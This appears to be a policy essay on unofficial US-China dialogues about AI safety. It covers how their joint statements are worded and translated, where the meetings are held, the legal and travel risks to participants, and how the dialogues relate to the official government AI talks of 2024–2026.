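After its off-the-record meeting in Beijing in October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published an agreement that names the delegates. The agreement mentions a TikTok deal reached after the meeting, so the organizers took longer to finish it than IDAIS usually does. That would have given delegates more time to check the wording with people at home.

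The delegates recommended that the two governments begin talks on AI safety and security, focusing on "interoperable" methods of evaluation, which they considered more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Each country would keep its own tests, but experts in the other country could understand and use the results. For example, if an American laboratory and a Chinese one both measured how often a model helps with a cyberattack, they could agree on what counts as help without sharing the attacks. This is about as close to a data exchange as a statement of principle can come, since the two sides would agree on the form of the data and leave governments to decide whether to share any.

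Other recommendations were more political. The delegates wanted the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They also wanted both countries to support international AI summits and promote red lines for AI safety through the United Nations and elsewhere.

The agreement attributes some views to a whole delegation. The American side recognized that China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, affect the American semiconductor and defense industries. The Chinese side acknowledged that these controls could reduce China's market share. Neither admission is a secret, but the second is a mild criticism of Chinese government policy. Anyone can look up who was on the Chinese delegation, and because readers cannot tell which delegate made the criticism, all of them have to answer for it to some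 extent.

### When both sides sign but mean different things

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which could cause trouble in a signed text. Suppose a statement says that developers must meet strict *anquan* requirements before releasing a model. An American signatory may think of tests for biological weapons risks or loss of control. A Chinese official may also think of political stability and data protection, and could cite the sentence in support of stricter censorship. Both delegations would have agreed in good faith, and neither would notice the difference in interpretation until somebody tried to apply the requirements.

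The National Committee's delegates dealt with this in the most sensible way, by writing the difference into the agreement. But that works only for differences that participants have noticed.

"Human control" may be another example. IDAIS participants use it in a technical sense, to mean that people can correct an AI system or shut it down. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, cited in a DigiChina *Forum* discussion of a speech by Xi Jinping, suggests a wider meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power. A government could meet the technical standard but fail the wider one, for instance if officials could switch off an AI system at any time but never questioned its advice.

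Translation can also add differences. In the English version of the London statement, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they should commit to working together on prevention, which is a bigger promise. The last part of the English version warns that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, but the Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

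These are probably slips, but the definition of a non-state actor could matter more. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese version covers anyone who acts without a government's authorization. A private company that hacks foreign targets under a government contract seems to fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. American prosecutors alleged a similar arrangement in 2025, when they charged employees of a Chinese company with hacking for China's security services. If the two governments ever turned the London statement into an agreement, they might disagree about its central term.

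### A consensus on research

Organizers can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on research instead of policy. The best example involves many countries rather than two. In May 2026 the government of Singapore brought together scientists, companies and government safety institutes for two days, and in July it published a report on the research they considered most urgent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

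More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in their individual capacities. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so the report has far more company participation than any IDAIS statement. All four IDAIS conveners sat on its steering committee.

A company employee can contribute to such a report more easily because she is not asking her employer to stop doing anything. One priority is to find tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Another is to remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models so thoroughly that users cannot easily train it back in. American and Chinese companies can both want these things without trusting each other. Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors often lose little or nothing by sharing what researchers learn about such problems, except when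 it involves sensitive intellectual property.

Contributors to the Singapore report are also less exposed than the eight Americans on the National Committee's list, because they are part of a large international group and the report names its lead writers. But a list of research priorities puts little pressure on governments, and the report sets no limits that a developer could be accused of breaking.

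### What participants give up when they sign

Even under the Chatham House Rule, a signature shows that someone supported the text and usually that they attended, but not what they said in the discussion.

A signed statement stays public when politics change. In January 2025, four months after the Venice meeting, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List. Americans who had signed a statement with the company's chief scientist had broken no rule, but a hostile congressional aide can now find their names alongside his. Chinese signatories face a different risk. The Beijing statement proposes denying countries access to global markets unless an international audit finds that their AI regulations meet global standards, so a Chinese scientist who signed it has publicly endorsed foreign inspection of her own government's rules. Chinese officials reportedly welcomed the statement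 at the time, but she has no guarantee that their successors will.

Organizers can reduce this exposure. IDAIS lists a few signatories without a job title or employer, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. It does not explain why, but leaving out an affiliation could help someone whose institution does not want to appear to endorse the text.

The secretariat of an April 2026 conference at Asilomar in California, rather than the participants, adopted principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the secretariat based them on discussions among more than 100 experts. Having the secretariat adopt the principles protects the experts, who do not have to defend every sentence. But readers cannot tell how many of the experts agreed,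 so the principles carry less weight than a text they had signed.

The need for signatures also affects the wording. If one person objects to a number, replacing it with an adjective is often quicker than persuading them. This may have happened to the funding target. In Oxford and Beijing, participants called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In Venice, they asked for new funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The two requests are not identical, and there is no record of an argument about the figure. But the second is vague enough that a government could claim to have met it without doing anything.

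Vague wording is sometimes justified, because scientists at a private dialogue may have no good basis for choosing an exact threshold, and a precise number could be out of date within months. But a reader can't tell whether a vague phrase reflects uncertainty or a disagreement that participants chose to hide.

For the same reason, dissent is hard to find in these texts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. In his own presentation, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he suggests red lines for humans as well as for AI, and asks whether human control might itself bring catastrophe. This does not show that he objected to anything in Beijing, and he may have developed the idea later. But people who read only the Beijing statement would not know that one of its signatories has questioned human control, which is basic to it.

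As a partial remedy, Guest and colleagues suggest that a readout could list the questions on which participants remain uncertain or disagree, partly so that researchers and funders know where to focus. Such a list would also help officials, who need to know where an agreement is likely to break down. IDAIS could add one to its statements without revealing who held which view.

### Should a dialogue publish a consensus at all?

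Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins and the think tank New America, took part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She found them very substantive, and told NPR that participants could discuss sensitive issues more candidly and did not "feel the need to come to any consensus that would become public".

Not having to publish a statement might help, because participants who must agree on a text by the last day may spend the meeting defending positions they want in it. Someone who admits on the first morning that her country's testing rules are weak also gives the other side an argument for the drafting session. But Sacks was describing meetings she attended and did not compare them with similar meetings that ended in a statement. The privacy of the discussions may have mattered more than the lack of a final text.

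After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations. If he is right, the statements influenced policy in a way that a frank but unreported conversation could not easily have done, because an official can show a minister a published text. Zhang is well placed to hear about this in Beijing, but he co-founded IDAIS and gave no example of a policy that a statement had changed.

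ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives his claim some outside support. It reports that statements from unofficial dialogues, including the first two IDAIS meetings, have informed official negotiations. This could mean that negotiators adopted a proposal, or only that they had read it. Many of the proposals were also already in circulation. Guest and colleagues' October 2023 guide discusses licensing for the most powerful models, safety tests before release and better monitoring of incidents, and takes most of these ideas from earlier papers. A government that later adopted one of them could have found it in several places.

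Guest and colleagues see another benefit in publishing, even if no official follows the recommendations. American and Chinese developers might both neglect safety because each assumes that the other will. That assumption becomes harder to maintain if experts from both countries publicly say they are worried, whereas a private conversation can reassure only the people who hear about it.

A published text can also save other organizers from repeating the same work. *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, by Founders Pledge, an organization that advises philanthropists, says that people who run these dialogues know little about one another's meetings. As a result, leading Chinese experts are invited to several dialogues on similar topics while other important topics get no attention. It proposes a private coordination meeting in Washington twice a year, where organizers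 could share information without publishing it.

Some people doubt that principles are the right subject. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) argues that the most productive talks on AI and military security will probably be unofficial ones "concentrating on practice rather than principles". Even matching declarations by the two governments would be difficult to verify and enforce, and a statement by private experts would be even harder. But a simulated crisis can teach participants something whether or not anyone signs a text. They might discover, for example, that neither side knows whom to call if an AI system starts attacking a power grid.

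This argument is persuasive for military talks, where officials have a specific accident to avoid. It is harder to apply to the safety of commercial models, because the most useful examples of practice are the unpublished failures and test results that participants cannot share. Participants can avoid this problem by running a simulation with an invented case or by discussing how to compare tests. The second option is one reason the National Committee's proposal on evaluation is more promising than another list of red lines.

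Sacks and Zhang also disagree less than it first seems, because she is describing what happens in the room and he is describing what officials can do with the result. An organizer who wants both a frank discussion and a published statement could hold the discussion first and ask only at the end whether participants want to publish anything. The participants would have to believe they can say no, and they will not believe this if the organizer has already promised funders a statement or arranged to present one to ministers the next morning.

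## What does meeting in a third country change?

Meeting outside both the United States and mainland China can make it harder for the other side's authorities to detain or search a participant, and participants don't need a visa from the other side. It can also make the meeting seem less like one side's event and give people more chance to talk between sessions. It has much less effect on which laws apply to what they say.

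### Where the dialogues have met

| Dialogue | Known meeting places |
|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | "Neutral countries", including Germany (Munich, February 2024) |
| Experts on military AI | Thailand (May 2024) |
| IDAIS | Near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London |
| National Committee | Beijing (October 2025) |
| Track 1.5 Dialogue | Beijing (August 2026) |

None of these meetings took place in the United States.

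Brookings does not explain its choice of venues. It says the two teams deliberately kept their work discreet, partly to help their governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. A meeting far from both capitals attracts less attention. Germany is an American ally, so "neutral" seems to mean only that neither team was at home. The Munich meeting was on the last day of the city's annual security conference, which some participants may have been attending anyway.

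The Thailand meeting took place at about the same time as the first official AI talks, in Geneva. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, Shanahan and another American participant asked the outlet not to publish until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". They gave no reason for choosing Thailand, an American treaty ally that also has good relations with Beijing.

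Guest and colleagues make the fullest published argument for a neutral venue. They suggest Singapore or Switzerland because both have fairly good relations with the US and China. They borrow their criteria from Peter Jones, a Canadian who has run many Track II meetings. He looks for a place that gives neither side more symbolic control and has good flights, manageable visa rules, comfortable rooms and opportunities to socialize. Guest and colleagues expect people to be more willing to attend such a meeting and to speak more freely there. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the same dialogue held in one of the two countries and in a third.

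### Arrest, exit bans and searches

For Americans, the clearest advantage of Singapore over Beijing is that Chinese police cannot stop them from going home. The State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026) of September 4 puts mainland China at Level 2 of 4, "exercise increased caution", and warns of arbitrary enforcement, exit bans and unjust detention. It also says academics, former officials and people on US government programs have faced questioning, detention or expulsion, and that Chinese authorities have disproportionately investigated Americans of Chinese descent for espionage. Travelers may learn of an exit ban only when they try to leave, and may have no way to contest it in court.

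In April 2025, an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office went to Chengdu to see his family. State security officers took his passport, credit card and devices, and questioned him about his army service maintaining helicopters, according to TRT World's *Exit bans, corporate curbs, and espionage fears*. He had reportedly left his government job off his visa application. The officers later returned the passport but would not let him leave China. Many Track II participants are former officials, so they should fill in the visa application with particular care.

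In the other case, the Chinese authorities barred Mao Chenyue, a managing director at the American bank Wells Fargo, from leaving the country during a business trip. China's Foreign Ministry said she was involved in a criminal investigation and had to cooperate, but called it an "individual case", as TRT World's *China confirms exit ban on Wells Fargo banker amid criminal probe* reports. Wells Fargo suspended all employee travel to China. A university or AI company might do the same after a similar case, and a dialogue in Beijing would then lose participants who had never been in danger themselves.

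Neither person in these cases was attending a policy dialogue, and the State Department has also applied its Level 2 travel advisory to France and Germany. James Zimmerman, a lawyer in Beijing, told TRT World that most exit bans have a legitimate legal basis, though China has misused some, including for political reasons.

The text of China's new border rules issued by the State Council (2026) mentions refusing blacklisted foreigners travel documents or entry, not exit, although Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) claims that Article 5 lets the authorities stop them from leaving. Foreigners can still receive exit bans under older laws, including the counterespionage law.

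Hong Kong is not a good substitute for a third country. The State Department advises the same level of caution there as on the mainland. Since March 2026, refusing to give Hong Kong police a password in a national security case has been a crime.

Chinese participants have their own reasons to avoid the United States. In July 2020 the FBI arrested Tang Juan, a visiting cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis, and accused her of hiding military ties on her visa application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. American border officers can also search phones and laptops without a warrant, and VOA reports that they have searched the devices of Chinese academics with valid visas. Such searches are rare, affecting about 47,000 of more than 400 million travelers in the 2024 fiscal year, but a Chinese AI researcher is probably much more likely to be searched than a tourist.

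Participants can still be searched on the way home. Under China's exit and entry law, published in English as *Order of the President of the People’s Republic of China*, border officers may inspect the belongings of anyone entering or leaving. A Chinese professor who returns from Singapore with handwritten notes on who said what could therefore expose her colleagues. It is safest not to carry such notes across any border.

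A third country may also act for one of the rivals, as Canada did when it arrested the Huawei executive at Washington's request. In October 2015 Gui Minhai, a Swedish publisher of books critical of China's leaders, disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand and was later found to be in Chinese custody. An AI expert is a much less likely target than either of them, but anyone who already has a dispute with one of the governments should ask how closely the host country cooperates with that government.

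### Visas

In April 2026 the Chinese government said that American border officers at Seattle's airport had questioned about 20 Chinese scholars on their way to an academic conference and refused them entry. All of them had visas, according to AP's *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (2026). This is China's account, and AP was still seeking comment from the American border agency when it published the story. Reuters' *China issues US safety alert for citizens* reports that the Chinese government then advised citizens not to enter the United States through Seattle. Losing 20 people this way would leave a dialogue in San Francisco without a Chinese delegation.

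A refusal can also have lasting effects. VOA, citing The Guardian, reports that border officers at Washington's Dulles airport turned back a Yale student halfway through her doctorate and banned her from the country for five years. A junior researcher who hopes to work in the United States might reasonably decide that a two-day meeting there is not worth the risk.

Singapore and Thailand make this much easier. Both agreed with China in 2024 to waive visas for short visits, and Americans don't need one for a short stay in either country. Switzerland is less convenient because it belongs to Europe's Schengen area, for which Chinese citizens usually need a visa. The United States requires a visa even from passengers who are only changing planes, so a Chinese scholar should not travel to a neutral country through an American airport.

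A third country may be the only place where a dialogue can include some Americans. In January 2021 China banned 28 people connected with the first Trump administration from entering the mainland, Hong Kong or Macau. They included Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser known for his hard line on Beijing. Guest and colleagues want organizers to invite people with a range of views about the other country, but organizers of a meeting in Beijing could not include Pottinger.

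### Neutral ground and informal conversation

If a meeting takes place in Beijing, a critic in Congress can say the Americans went to China to be lectured. That attack is harder to make about a meeting in Geneva, though the critic can still object to who attended. Chinese participants may face similar criticism at home if they travel to Washington while the US government is tightening chip controls.

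A venue can seem neutral to one side but not to the other. Germany, Britain and Italy, all NATO members, have each hosted one of these dialogues. Chinese experts attended, so NATO membership evidently doesn't rule out a venue, but Singapore or Switzerland would be easier to defend in Beijing.

Organizers could instead alternate between the two countries, but American visa and border problems make this difficult. IDAIS has met twice in China and never in the United States.

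The social benefit may matter more than the symbolism. When everyone stays in the same hotel, they have breakfast together and nobody goes back to the office in the evening. Guest and colleagues note that the Pugwash Conferences had a busy social program, which gave participants more chances for informal conversation. A Chinese professor who will not criticize her government's testing rules in front of the whole group might do so on a walk with one American. An organizer can arrange some of this anywhere, such as at a country house outside Beijing, so a neutral country helps but is not essential.

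Meeting in a third country also doesn't keep intelligence services away. The anonymous former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was sure that every meeting included someone "whose job it is to collect information on us". He didn't mind, because he wanted Chinese officials to hear his arguments and thought an intelligence report would reach them faster. For participants who do mind, phones are another risk. The State Department advises Americans to assume that China's security services can read messages on Chinese apps even when the user is abroad, so participants can't count on a WeChat group chat being more private because they are outside China.

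### The laws that follow participants abroad

Chinese secrecy law still applies to a Chinese citizen who speaks in Singapore. Article 7 of China's Criminal Law covers crimes that citizens commit abroad, though the authorities may decline to pursue an ordinary citizen if the maximum sentence is three years or less. Illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization or person normally carries five to ten years in prison under Article 111. The Counterespionage Law also implies that people can be punished for what they do overseas, because it offers leniency to those who were coerced or tricked into harming national security while abroad if they promptly report it to an embassy, or to state security after returning.

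The authorities may not need a trial to stop a Chinese participant from leaving the country again. Under Article 4 of the State Council's border rules, a Chinese citizen whose illegal activities abroad endanger national security or interests can receive an exit ban of six months to three years, starting when she returns. A central government department can impose the ban, or a provincial government can do so after an embassy or other body has checked the facts. Officials need not tell her about the ban if doing so might affect national security, so she could receive one for a remark she made in Geneva and learn of it only when she next tries to leave China.

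Spoken technical advice may create a separate legal risk. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies to ask whether a conversation or a portable device could transfer controlled technology across a border. China can bar a citizen from leaving, with no fixed end date, for breaking its export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator says the new rules are not aimed at ordinary travelers with legitimate reasons to go abroad. An AI researcher with unpublished results may not be sure that she counts as an ordinary traveler.

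Chinese criminal law applies less broadly to foreigners abroad than to Chinese citizens. Article 8 of the Criminal Law covers crimes foreigners commit abroad against China only if the minimum sentence is at least three years and the act is also a crime where it took place. An American who hears a Chinese work secret in Switzerland is probably safe while she stays out of China, but travelling there later could put her at risk.

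American export rules treat a conversation in Singapore almost exactly like one in Beijing. They cover spoken exchanges of controlled technology with a foreigner "in the United States or abroad", and they depend on the listener's nationality rather than the city. An American in Singapore who explains unpublished, controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen is treated as sending it from Singapore to China, and needs the same licence she would need to send it there directly. Published information is exempt, so limiting the discussion to public sources protects her far more than the venue does.

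The Logan Act applies to American citizens "wherever" they may be. Americans with security clearances must report private trips to Switzerland as well as to China.

### Permission to leave China

A Chinese participant may still need permission to attend. Leading AI specialists at private companies now need official approval for any trip abroad, and Human Rights Watch says authorities increasingly require lower-level public employees, including university staff, to hand in their passports. A lecturer who has handed in her passport has to ask for it back before she can fly to Singapore, so her employer will know about the trip and can stop it without giving a legal reason.

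Song and Guan point out that even if an employer has approved a trip, another authority can still impose a lawful exit ban on the traveler. They also say that China may not ban people from leaving solely because of their occupation, but the approval system for AI specialists seems to restrict their travel without a formal ban.

Foreign organizers can increase the risk to Chinese guests by being too discreet in invitation letters. Under Article 3 of the new border rules, whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and Chinese border officers can ask travelers for documents and electronic data to support their stated reason for travel. If the letter describes a dialogue on military AI as a computer science workshop, the guest may have to repeat a false statement to an officer, so a short but accurate letter is safer.

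People who go abroad are still within Beijing's reach when they return. Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, had moved to Singapore before Meta tried to buy it. Chinese authorities still barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the deal, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times. Most dialogue participants have families and careers in China, so they have to go back.

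### Why some organizers choose Beijing or Shanghai

A neutral venue costs more because both delegations have to travel. The National Committee brought eight Americans to Beijing in October 2025 and met at least twice as many Chinese participants. In Singapore, the organizer would have had to pay for at least 16 more flights and hotel rooms, or invite fewer people. Organizers who shorten a list usually cut junior researchers before senior professors, even though the junior researchers may know the technical work best and will still be working on AI in 20 years.

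A meeting in Beijing also gives Americans access to people who would not travel to meet them. A minister might give a group an hour in Beijing but is unlikely to fly to Venice for it. Chinese government departments and local authorities took part in the Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing, and scientists at the IDAIS meeting there could present their red lines to senior officials and chief executives the day after agreeing on them.

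The same is true of companies. Senior people from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist also signed in Venice, so foreign travel was possible in 2024. The 2026 travel limits have made such travel harder, and a meeting in China may now be the only realistic option for some Chinese researchers.

Shanghai also has an advantage in July, when its World Artificial Intelligence Conference brings executives and officials to the city. IDAIS met there in July 2025. Organizers rarely publish their reasons, but they probably chose these venues more for access and convenience than out of any preference for Chinese rules.

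Meeting in mainland China shifts risk toward the Americans. The Chinese participants no longer need permission to travel, but the Americans risk an exit ban, and the Chinese authorities have more say over the event. This may be a reasonable tradeoff if most of the Americans are academics without government ties. It is worse for retired generals and intelligence officials, who have more to fear from Chinese state security and can usually brief Washington themselves. The American team in Thailand, for example, met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to do so again afterward.

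### Inviting experts from other countries

Organizers can also make a meeting less bilateral by inviting people from other countries. This choice is separate from the venue, since a dialogue in Singapore may have no Singaporean participants and one in Beijing can include Canadians. Guest and colleagues generally favor inviting them. Other countries have AI experts and make their own AI rules, and some governments see meetings of only a few great powers as less legitimate. Participants from a third country may also stop Americans and Chinese from treating every point as a gain for one side and a loss for the other.

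But guests from other countries may tilt the meeting toward the American side, because many of the leading experts come from US allies. If an organizer adds three Britons, two Canadians and a Japanese scientist to a meeting of ten Americans and ten Chinese, the Chinese side may feel that it faces sixteen people instead of ten. An organizer who wants more balance but worries about finding enough experts in neutral or China-allied countries could invite one or two people from those countries for a specific job, such as chairing the discussion.

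More countries also bring more opinions and interests, which makes agreement harder. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, contributors from many countries did agree on research priorities, but this required their governments to give up very little. Agreeing on when a developer must delay a model would be harder, especially for countries whose companies are trying to catch up.

When a large group gets stuck, Guest and colleagues recommend giving the question to a smaller one. They cite Jones, who thought that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where their full delegations could not, because they did the same kind of work. In an AI dialogue, two American and two Chinese participants who have all tested models for hacking ability could work on a definition over lunch while the others discuss something else. This gives a larger meeting some of the ease of a bilateral one.

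Under export rules, an American may be free to tell a British colleague something that she would need a licence to tell a Chinese one, so a mixed group has to follow the strictest rule that applies to anyone present.

Experts from third countries can also be detained, searched or refused entry. China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian, after the Huawei arrest. In March 2025 American border officers searched the devices of a French scientist on his way to a conference near Houston and refused him entry. Eos' *French scientist en route to conference denied U.S. entry for Trump-critical messages* reports that the officers found private messages criticizing the Trump administration's treatment of science. The US government denied that politics was the reason and said he was carrying confidential information from an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

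## What role do officials play, and does their approval protect anyone?

Participants can be accused of conducting foreign policy without permission, and neither anonymity nor a neutral venue such as Geneva answers that complaint. Organizers who worry about it turn to officials, whose role can range from reading an email about a dialogue to leading one of the delegations. Closer involvement usually gives participants better evidence that their government approved, but it also gives the government more control over what they say.

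### Five degrees of involvement

| What officials do | Evidence of permission | Audience for the ideas | Answer to the charge of private diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear about the meeting beforehand | Weak, unless they reply in writing | None yet | Participants hid nothing |
| Get a briefing afterwards | None | Good | Participants helped their own government |
| Attend one session | Moderate | Good but brief | Depends on whose officials came |
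| Attend in a personal capacity | Strong | Very good | Strong for that government's citizens |
| Lead a delegation | Complete | Direct | The meeting is no longer private |

Suppose an American professor emails the State Department the date of a meeting, its agenda and the names of the Chinese institutes. If nobody replies, she can show only that she was open about it. A friendly reply is better, but it may mean only that one official saw no problem. The Logan Act concerns contacts made without the government's authority, and an official who knows about a meeting has not necessarily authorized it. Her Chinese counterpart may have to inform officials because he needs approval to travel, so he arrives with firmer evidence of permission than she does.

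Briefing officials after a dialogue comes too late to serve as permission, but it gets the ideas to people who can use them. The American team in Thailand, for example, planned to brief the Pentagon on its return. Briefings also let American participants argue that they serve their government's interests. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials made a similar case in July 2026 for renewed official talks, which they said would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may work well in Congress, but a critic in Beijing could quote it as proof that Americans attend dialogues to collect intelligence, and the Chinese participants would have to answer for that.

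When officials attend only one session, they can hear the ideas directly and ask questions, and the experts still have most of the meeting to themselves. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials stay longer. They attend in a personal capacity, so they can explore an idea without committing their ministries. Other participants will still treat their remarks as hints about policy, which is much of the reason for inviting them. A scholar who would otherwise criticize a ministry may keep quiet in front of its officials.

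Officials lead the delegations in Track I talks, but a private expert can join as an adviser. That role would protect her from accusations of private diplomacy, though she could say only what the head of the delegation allowed.

### Whose officials came?

The IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 shows that this protection can be uneven. On the second day, after agreeing on their red lines, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials were enthusiastic about the statement, and the discussion centered on the need for countries to cooperate.

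The order of events protected the scientists' independence, because officials could not strike out a red line before the group had agreed on it. Still, the Chinese scientists presumably knew on the first day which officials they would meet on the second. They also got a sign that their government approved. The Western scientists got a hearing in Beijing but no evidence of official support to show in Washington, since the announcement mentions no American official. A hostile reader could even describe the second day as foreign experts lobbying the Chinese government. The announcement doesn't name the Chinese officials either, so a participant would find it hard to prove their support later.

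Six months later in Venice, the scientists presented their statement to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Former heads of state can call their successors, and they know which proposals a cabinet would reject at once. But they cannot give anyone permission, so their presence gave participants very little protection.

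The Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 involved government more directly. Chinese government agencies took part and the state broadcaster reported the meeting, so a Chinese scholar who attended had very clear evidence of official approval. The Americans, who included people from the Asia Society, had no comparable evidence if no American official was there. Their access to Chinese officials was useful for spreading ideas, but it also made a charge of private diplomacy more plausible. An organizer could give the Americans similar evidence by inviting someone from the American embassy.

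### When officials use the dialogue themselves

Officials sometimes go beyond tolerating a dialogue and use the private experts in it as messengers. Sarah Beran told NPR that the Biden White House floated ideas about renewed military talks through Track II and then negotiated them formally. She is a good witness because she was on the government's side of the exchange. But she did not say which dialogues her team used or how the Chinese side responded, and Biden and Xi might have restored the military contacts at their 2023 summit without this preparation.

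A participant who carries an idea for the White House has its full approval but may find that hard to prove. The method works because the idea does not look official. If Beijing reacts badly or a newspaper finds out, the government can say that a private citizen was speaking for himself. The participant could ask for written instructions, but an official who wants to be able to deny the message has good reason to refuse.

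Jack Shanahan goes further, claiming that years of quiet Track II talks made possible the 2024 agreement on human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best evidence for his claim is the earlier understanding between the Brookings and Tsinghua teams. According to Beran, American officials of the period did take ideas to and from Track II meetings, though her story was about a different subject.

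Other explanations also fit. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the agreement to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. The United States had made its half of the commitment before those talks. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. The open question is why China agreed that November. Chinese experts may have returned from Track II meetings and persuaded officials that the idea was safe. China may also have agreed because it gave up nothing by doing so, as Xi was unlikely to let a machine make such a decision.

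A draft of the agreement that borrowed wording from a dialogue, or a Chinese negotiator's account of where the idea came from, would help settle the question. Neither seems to be public. The private talks plausibly made the agreement easier, but there is no good evidence that it would have been impossible without them. There is also only one case to judge from. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in summer 2026, calls the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two governments had reached.

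### The official talks

White House and State Department officials met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for the first official talks. The Foreign Ministry's North America department led the delegation, which also included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs notes that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which normally negotiates on global AI governance, did not lead. It infers that China saw the talks mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, while the Americans came to discuss AI risks.

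The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI sector. Both called the discussion constructive, but they agreed on nothing more specific than that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance. The channel lapsed when the American administration changed. The Asia Society blames the channel's staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran it had neither technical expertise in the most capable models nor authority over them. Politics alone may explain the lapse, since according to Geopolitechs the new administration was lukewarm about safety talks and cared more about chip controls.

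Trump and Xi agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI on May 19, before the White House had formally confirmed it. Trump told Fox News he wanted guardrails, but said it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks.

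They took about four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held the session during a round of trade talks in the United States in September. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Both men also lead the trade negotiations, so the same team now handles AI safety and tariffs.

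At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of the next exchange. The US government calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". The US government promises the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promises it "in November 2026".

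By early December, no public report seemed to confirm that this exchange had taken place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not announced a date. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date. On November 24, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next round as upcoming. The two sides may have met without announcing it, or postponed the session. They may also count their discussions in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi met there around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19, and ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported Bessent saying beforehand that the Americans would focus on AI there.

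The Shenzhen talks may have produced a second understanding. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes it, so the evidence is one American official's account.

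### Do private participants still need cover?

Official talks make the subject more respectable. Before the September summit, Beran told NPR that the National Committee was working out how to use whatever the two presidents said as a starting point for its next Track II meeting. Samm Sacks thought the governments could help most by signaling at a high level that they needed to address AI safety together. A Chinese professor who wants permission to attend a dialogue can now cite an agreement by Xi, which a university administrator should find hard to ignore.

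Both governments have also been friendly to unofficial contacts in general terms. Bessent previewed the Shenzhen talks at the National Committee's 60th anniversary dinner on November 10, where the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. A critic would now struggle to claim that the committee works in secret from the government. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson says China wants to keep talking through the official dialogue "and other channels". He did not say which channels, so a Chinese scholar would be unwise to treat this as approval for any particular meeting.

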